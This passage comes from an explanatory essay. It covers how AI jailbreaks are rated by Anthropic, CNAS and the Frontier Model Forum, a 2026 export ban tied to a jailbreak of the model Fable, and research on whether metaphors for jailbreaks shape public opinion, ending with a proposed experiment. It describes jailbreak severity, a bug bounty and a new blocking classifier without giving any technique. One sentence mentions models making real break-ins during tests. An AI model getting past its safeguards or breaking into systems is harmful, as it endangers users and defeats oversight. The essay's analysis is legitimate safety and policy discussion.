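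In a CNAS analysis published on June 26, before Anthropic released its scale, Ben Hayum proposed a different set of four axes for rating jailbreaks. Universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the answers are) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the technique) roughly match axes on Anthropic's scale. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an extended autonomous task. Anthropic doesn't score depth separately.

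The larger difference is that Hayum wanted the government to do the rating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. The government would then base its response on the result, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. In the Fable case, this would have meant checking whether GPT-5.5 could do the same before issuing an order rather than after. It would also have taken the decision about the baseline away from the companies.

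Anthropic immediately used its own scale in a programme that invites outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, presents this as a change in the status of jailbreaks, which OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still didn't cover.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" to it, though the site couldn't confirm that Anthropic contributed to the new one. The framework again has four scores, each from zero to three, for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain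 still matters most. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, which partly answers the objection about the baseline.

In early December 2026, the framework was still a draft, open for comments until December 21, and the Forum advised against relying on it before then. The framework answers the complaint that one company was assessing its own work, but the Forum, which now sets the criteria, belongs to the developers collectively.

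Few people know whether the government uses any such scale. The White House finished a voluntary framework for assessing advanced models by its deadline at the start of August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials wouldn't disclose its contents. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) confirms that they had no plans to publish it. An agreed public definition of "a serious jailbreak" was supposed to prevent another episode like the one in June, but the government, the most important user of the term, hasn't given one.

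### How much the word mattered

The word "jailbreak" can't explain the ban by itself. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, two months before the ban. Anthropic describes universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, but the US government did not use export controls against GPT-5.5.

The cases differed in other ways that probably mattered more. Anthropic had helped give Mythos, the model Fable was built on, a reputation for exceptional hacking ability. The AI Daily Brief summarises Sacks's argument that the company had asked for regulation, marketed Mythos as a cyber weapon, and then refused to act when a partner found a jailbreak. The warning also came from Jassy, who headed one of the world's largest companies and could reach the Treasury Secretary by phone. He reportedly said that researchers had got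 help with cyberattacks from a public model, which would have alarmed officials even without the word "jailbreak".

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that bringing her in may have helped trigger the controls. Chris Krebs, a security official whom President Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis, which apparently made matters worse. The entrepreneur Erik Voorhees argued that the jailbreak was a pretext for punishing the company. The public evidence doesn't show which of these causes was decisive, and officials may have disagreed.

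It's also unclear what officials thought the word meant. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company could only infer that a jailbreak was the reason. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said executives told the administration that the technique was simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. The order stood, so either officials didn't accept this or they were worried about something else.

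The word seems to have shaped the later argument. Sacks's account is easy to follow because he treats a jailbreak as a defect, like a broken lock, that a responsible maker repairs once told about it. Anthropic had said at the launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, so finding one was routine in its use of the word. But it still used the same word for trivial and catastrophic failures, and had to add "potential", "narrow" and "non-universal" in a single phrase. Readers who overlooked those adjectives would have understood the word as Sacks did.

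The label may also have affected the remedy. Anthropic regarded the behaviour Amazon had reported as harmless, and would have had little reason to block it if everyone had described the finding as help with fixing bugs. Instead, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which seems to have been wrong. But she also predicted that trying would only make the model worse for defenders, and she seems to have been right about that, since Anthropic concedes that the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

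## Experiments and surveys on metaphor and public opinion

The idea that jailbreak language shapes public views of AI safety depends on a more general claim that metaphors can change what people want done about a problem. Psychologists have tested this claim for years, most famously with stories about crime. Their results suggest that metaphors can have an effect, but usually a small one. The experiments and surveys on AI described below mostly concern trust in AI products, and none showed participants a jailbreak story.

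### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers write two or more versions of a text that give the same facts in different words, and randomly assign each participant one to read. Everyone then answers the same questions. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, researchers can attribute a large enough gap between their answers to the wording.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) compared two metaphors for crime. They first asked 28 people what a city should do about an actual virus or an actual wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus, develop a vaccine and teach better hygiene, but they wanted to hunt the beast and then kill or cage it. If metaphors guide reasoning, readers should apply these ideas to crime, favoring social reform when crime is called a virus and police and prisons when it is called a beast.

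In one experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. In one version crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and in the other it was a virus infecting the city. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast emphasised enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as what had influenced them most. Most chose the crime statistics, which can't explain the gap because they were the same in both versions.

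In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested what caused the effect. Changing only one word in the first sentence, "beast" or "virus", still produced a gap (71% against 54%). There was no gap when participants thought of a synonym for one of the words and then read a report that contained neither, so thinking about beasts beforehand isn't enough. Moving the metaphor to the last sentence also removed the effect, at least on which aspect of the problem people chose to investigate. They concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows. In news stories, a metaphor in the headline would then have more influence than one near the end.

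Participants in a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. The metaphor still influenced their choices, even when they couldn't remember it.

### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the results of the original experiments could have other explanations. The report on Addison contained further metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", which could extend either the beast or the virus metaphor. Steen and colleagues wrote versions without these phrases. They also added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked about policies both before and after participants read the report. Participants ranked five policies and scored one point for each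 enforcement policy in their top two.

The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, the average score was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it called crime a "problem". Simply reading about crime had a much larger effect. In an American experiment that measured preferences before and after reading, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, and it rose whichever version people read.

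Something similar could easily happen with jailbreaks. A person who reads that a chatbot gave out dangerous instructions may lose trust in the company whether the article uses wall metaphors, spell metaphors or neither.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), the original researchers attributed the failed replication to the classification of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Steen and colleagues had classified it as leaning towards enforcement, based on ratings from 2011, but a new group of 242 people rated it as leaning towards reform in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the policy and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of those who read about a beast chose an enforcement policy first, compared with 29.6%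 of those who read about a virus. Under the old classification, the virus group had chosen enforcement more often.

The new ratings justify the change, but a result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is better evidence because it left out neighbourhood watches. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of those who had read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who had read about it as a virus. They call this statistically significant because significantly more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a weaker result, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

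Their estimate of the effect's importance also shrank. In 2011 they described it as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In 2015 they put it at 5 to 7 percentage points, whereas Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other participants to choose enforcement. They point out that they changed only one word, and that people in real debates repeat and extend their metaphors. That could make the effect larger outside the laboratory, although opponents there repeat their own metaphors too.

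Other researchers have replicated the crime experiment's result at least once, in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), which also raises the possibility that prior knowledge of a subject weakens the effect. Whether crime is called a "beast" or a "virus" probably affects some people's answers, but by much less than the 18 points in the first experiment.

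### How large the effects usually are

A meta-analysis, which combines many studies to estimate an average effect, is a better guide than any single experiment. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared political messages with and without a metaphor. It measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

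The average effect size (*d*) was 0.11, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the metaphor would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

This average can't settle the argument about crime. It leaves out the 2011 experiments, which had no version without a metaphor, but includes the four by Steen and colleagues (Burgers worked on both papers). Two metaphors that shift opinion in opposite directions could also differ more in effect from each other than either does from plain language.

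Brugman and colleagues found a larger effect when the metaphor was in a text's underlying idea (*d* = 0.22) than when it was in the choice of words, such as "battle" or "attack" in a text about politics (*d* = 0.04). An article can, for example, treat an election as a contest of tactics without using any military words. An article that describes a jailbreak as a break-in, with an intruder, a breach and a repair, may therefore influence readers more than the word "wall" does. However, articles built around different ideas often give different information too, so some of the larger effect may not come from metaphor.

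Metaphors also changed beliefs (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10), and had no clear effect on what people intended to do. If metaphors for jailbreaking work the same way, they are more likely to change what readers think happened than which laws they support.

An older meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), also found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message about a familiar subject used a single, new metaphor early on. Jailbreak stories often introduce the metaphor early, in the headline, but most readers aren't familiar with how a chatbot's safeguards work, and "jailbreak" is no longer new.

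*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds, with or without metaphors. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour, and its effects were small when people saw competing frames. People in experiments usually read one version of a story, while people following a public argument hear several. Anyone who followed the dispute over Claude Fable 5, for example, could hear both the government's description and Anthropic's, so the estimate for competing frames is probably the better guide to such cases.

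### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own metaphors instead of choosing metaphors for them to read, as an experimenter would. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in samples of about 1,000 a month. The samples matched the population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, though people who answer online surveys for money are probably more used to computers than most.

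Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. After discarding answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used a language model to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm grouped those with similar numbers. The researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 main types, including these:

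| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change |
| A child | 4% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
| A character from folklore | 1% | No clear change |
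| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

None of the 20 types is a fortress or a prisoner. That isn't strong evidence against those frames, because the question was about how AI works and didn't mention safety. People might describe a jailbreak differently.

The genie is the closest match to the summoning frame, but people who chose it mostly wrote about AI's seemingly magical abilities. The devil belongs to the folklore type, which also includes the fairy godmother and had only 78 answers in all. Willison worried that talk of spells would make AI seem beyond the public's control. The genie answers suggest a different risk, that describing AI as magic makes it seem more capable than it is. Cheng and colleagues also raise this risk and would rather people thought of AI as a tool.

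They also scored every metaphor for how human it made AI sound. For "AI is a teacher", for example, they used a language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" was in place of "AI", and how likely "it" was. If the human pronouns were more likely, the metaphor counted as human-like. For warmth, they measured whether a metaphor's meaning was closer to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones, and they measured competence the same way.

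The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%. The scoring can be crude for individual answers. For example, "shoddy thief" scored as warm, and a comparison with an imaginary friend scored as cold. Such errors matter less in an average of thousands of answers, unless they are all in the same direction.

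Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they wanted to use it. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 types of metaphor explained another 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

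The researchers say their data can't show what causes what. A person may distrust AI because they think of it as a thief, or call it a thief because they already distrust it. Someone whose drawings ended up in a model's training data might distrust AI and call it a thief for that reason. Since everyone gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, writing "thief" may also have lowered the trust some people reported.

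### Human-like descriptions and trust

Researchers have to choose the wording themselves to find out whether it causes the trust. Nanna Inie, who led the interviews with early jailbreakers, also led an experiment that did this, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). Her team invented 16 AI products, such as a legal adviser and a self-driving lorry, and wrote two short descriptions of each. One description used human-like language, in which the product might "know", "decide" or "tell" the user something, or have "neurons", and the other avoided such language.

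The 954 participants saw eight pairs of similar products. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had the human-like description and the other had the plain one. Some participants chose the product they would trust more for themselves, some chose the one they thought would work better for its users, and some made both choices.

When choosing for themselves, people picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other product 2,441 times. This 51% to 49% split could easily be due to chance. Answers to the other question split almost the same way.

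People did seem to prefer human-like wording for personal assistants and for systems that recommend hobbies or investments. For surveillance drones, they preferred the plain wording in the first of two rounds but not in the second. With so many comparisons, a few differences would probably look significant by chance. The participants' comments suggest that they cared more about what the product did than how it was described. One participant trusted AI more "to transport goods than people", and several said they had picked the lesser of two evils.

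Inie and colleagues had people choose between two different products, so larger differences between the products may have hidden a small effect of wording. Their design also couldn't detect a change in trust that affected both products equally. The descriptions were sales pitches in which nothing went wrong, and readers might pay more attention to human-like wording when they have to decide who is to blame for a failure.

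The result still helps interpret the survey by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who described AI with human-like metaphors tended to trust it somewhat more. If human-like language by itself produced much trust, it should have changed more choices in the experiment. People's own metaphors may mostly express opinions they already have, and briefly reading someone else's may do little to change those opinions.

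### Why opinion trends can't settle the question

A monthly poll could track public trust in AI safeguards, but it couldn't show whether jailbreak language had caused any change.

The trend towards warmer metaphors shows how hard it is to tell whether stories about jailbreaks affect public opinion. Cheng and colleagues began collecting answers a few months after DAN became famous, and jailbreaks kept circulating throughout the period, but this overlap doesn't show that the stories made AI seem friendlier. Over the same months, companies released better models and more people tried them, which the researchers consider part of the background to the change. Because they questioned a new sample each month, they also can't say whether any individual changed their mind.

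A fall in trust during the summer of 2026 would be just as hard to explain. Headlines about jailbreaks coincided with a government order against two models and real break-ins by models during tests. People might have trusted AI less because of those events, however journalists had described them. The language and the events also affect each other, because people describe serious incidents in stronger words.

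The meaning of a survey question can also change, as the meaning of the neighbourhood watch policy apparently did in three years. Someone asked in 2023 whether they trusted a chatbot's "guardrails" might have thought of rude jokes, while someone asked in 2026 might have thought of cyberattacks. The percentage who said yes could fall because people were judging the guardrails on a harder task, even if they thought the safeguards had improved.

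### What each frame would predict

A metaphor makes some conclusions easier to draw than others. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of metaphors for vaccines, gives the example of thinking of an argument as a war, which implies that the aim is to win. The same reasoning gives predictions for the four ways of describing a jailbreak:

| Frame | Who gets the blame | Trust in the company | Rules people would support |
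|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress | The attacker, and the company if its defences look weak | Falls, but recovers after a repair | Penalties for attackers and minimum security standards |
| Summoning | The company, for releasing something it doesn't understand | Falls, and a repair doesn't help much | Limits on building powerful models |
| Liberation | The company, for restricting the model | Falls because the company looks like a censor | Fewer compulsory safeguards and more control for users |
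| Bargaining | The user who deceived the model, and the model for giving in | Falls less, because the model takes part of the blame | Identity checks and closer supervision of models |

These are only guesses, and the effect of the summoning frame is the hardest to predict. Comparing a model to a demon should frighten people, but comparing it to a genie might impress them, and people who compared AI to a god trusted it more than average. Researchers testing this frame would need to specify which spirit is being summoned.

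Three of the frames could lower trust in the company to a similar degree, but for different reasons. People who read about a fortress may think the company is bad at security, while people who read about a prisoner may think it is good at control but misuses that control. A single question about trust would not distinguish these reasons, so a test should include separate questions about the company's competence and its motives.

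The most worrying prediction is that, under the bargaining frame, people who see the model as someone who should have known better may excuse the company that made it. Inie and colleagues mention a similar concern, that it is harder to hold anyone accountable when a system seems to act for itself.

### A test of the four frames

A suitable experiment would use several versions of a short news story about an invented company, each framing the same event differently. In the story, a user gets the company's chatbot to answer a request it normally refuses, and the company changes the chatbot a week later. Every version would be the same length and give the same facts, including what the answer contained and whether anyone was hurt. The headline and opening sentence would introduce the frame, and a few later phrases would continue it. The story might describe the user as breaking through the chatbot's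 defences, summoning a demon, setting the chatbot free or persuading it. None of these versions would use "jailbreak", because the word itself suggests an escape.

The experiment also needs a group that reads a plain version, in which the user gets an answer the chatbot normally refuses to give, and a group that reads about the company with no mention of a jailbreak. Comparing these two groups would show how much the news itself affects opinion. In the crime experiments, the news seems to have mattered more than the metaphor. The plain version wouldn't be perfectly neutral, because when Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people rate the crime texts, "problem" sounded much less severe than "beast" or "virus". The main comparison should therefore be between the four frames, after a separate group has checked that they sound about equally serious.

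How well a metaphor fits also depends on the type of answer the chatbot gives. Describing a jailbreak as liberation would sound absurd in a story about bomb instructions, and describing it as breaching a fortress would sound nearly as odd in one about a rude poem. Half the participants in each jailbreak group should therefore read about a dangerous answer, and half about a harmless one that the chatbot had no good reason to refuse. Otherwise the experiment might only show that people dislike a metaphor that doesn't fit.

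Participants would then do the following:

- divide 100 points of blame between the user, the company and the model
- rate the company's competence and its motives separately
- estimate how likely the same thing is to happen again after the repair
- say whether they support each of the rules in the table, shown in random order
- decide whether to send a prepared message about AI rules to their representative, since framing often changes opinions without changing behaviour

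As in the first crime experiment, the researchers should begin by asking other people what should happen in each literal situation, after someone breaks into a fortress, summons a demon, frees a prisoner or tricks a clerk. The answers would replace the guesses in the table, and the researchers should publish the resulting predictions before collecting data for the experiment itself. They should also check beforehand how people understand each rule, to avoid another argument like the one over neighbourhood watches.

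The experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each of its six groups, or 9,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in support for a rule that about half of people support. Cheng and colleagues recruited more people than that. A week later, half of those who had read one of the four frames could read a second article with a rival frame before answering the questions again, and the rest could answer them again without a second article. This would show whether any effect lasts and whether it remains after people read a rival frame.

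If all four groups gave nearly the same answers about blame, trust and rules, that would be evidence against the claim that these frames shape public views. With 1,600 people in each group, a measured difference close to zero would make a true difference of 5 points unlikely. If all four groups also trusted the company less than people who read nothing about a jailbreak, the news would be affecting opinion regardless of the metaphor. A null result wouldn't rule out a slow effect from years of hearing the same metaphor, which a single article can't reproduce.

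The frames might also affect support for rules that their metaphors don't imply. If the demon story raised support for every rule on the list, including penalties for users, readers would more likely have been reacting to its frightening tone than drawing the conclusions the metaphor implies.
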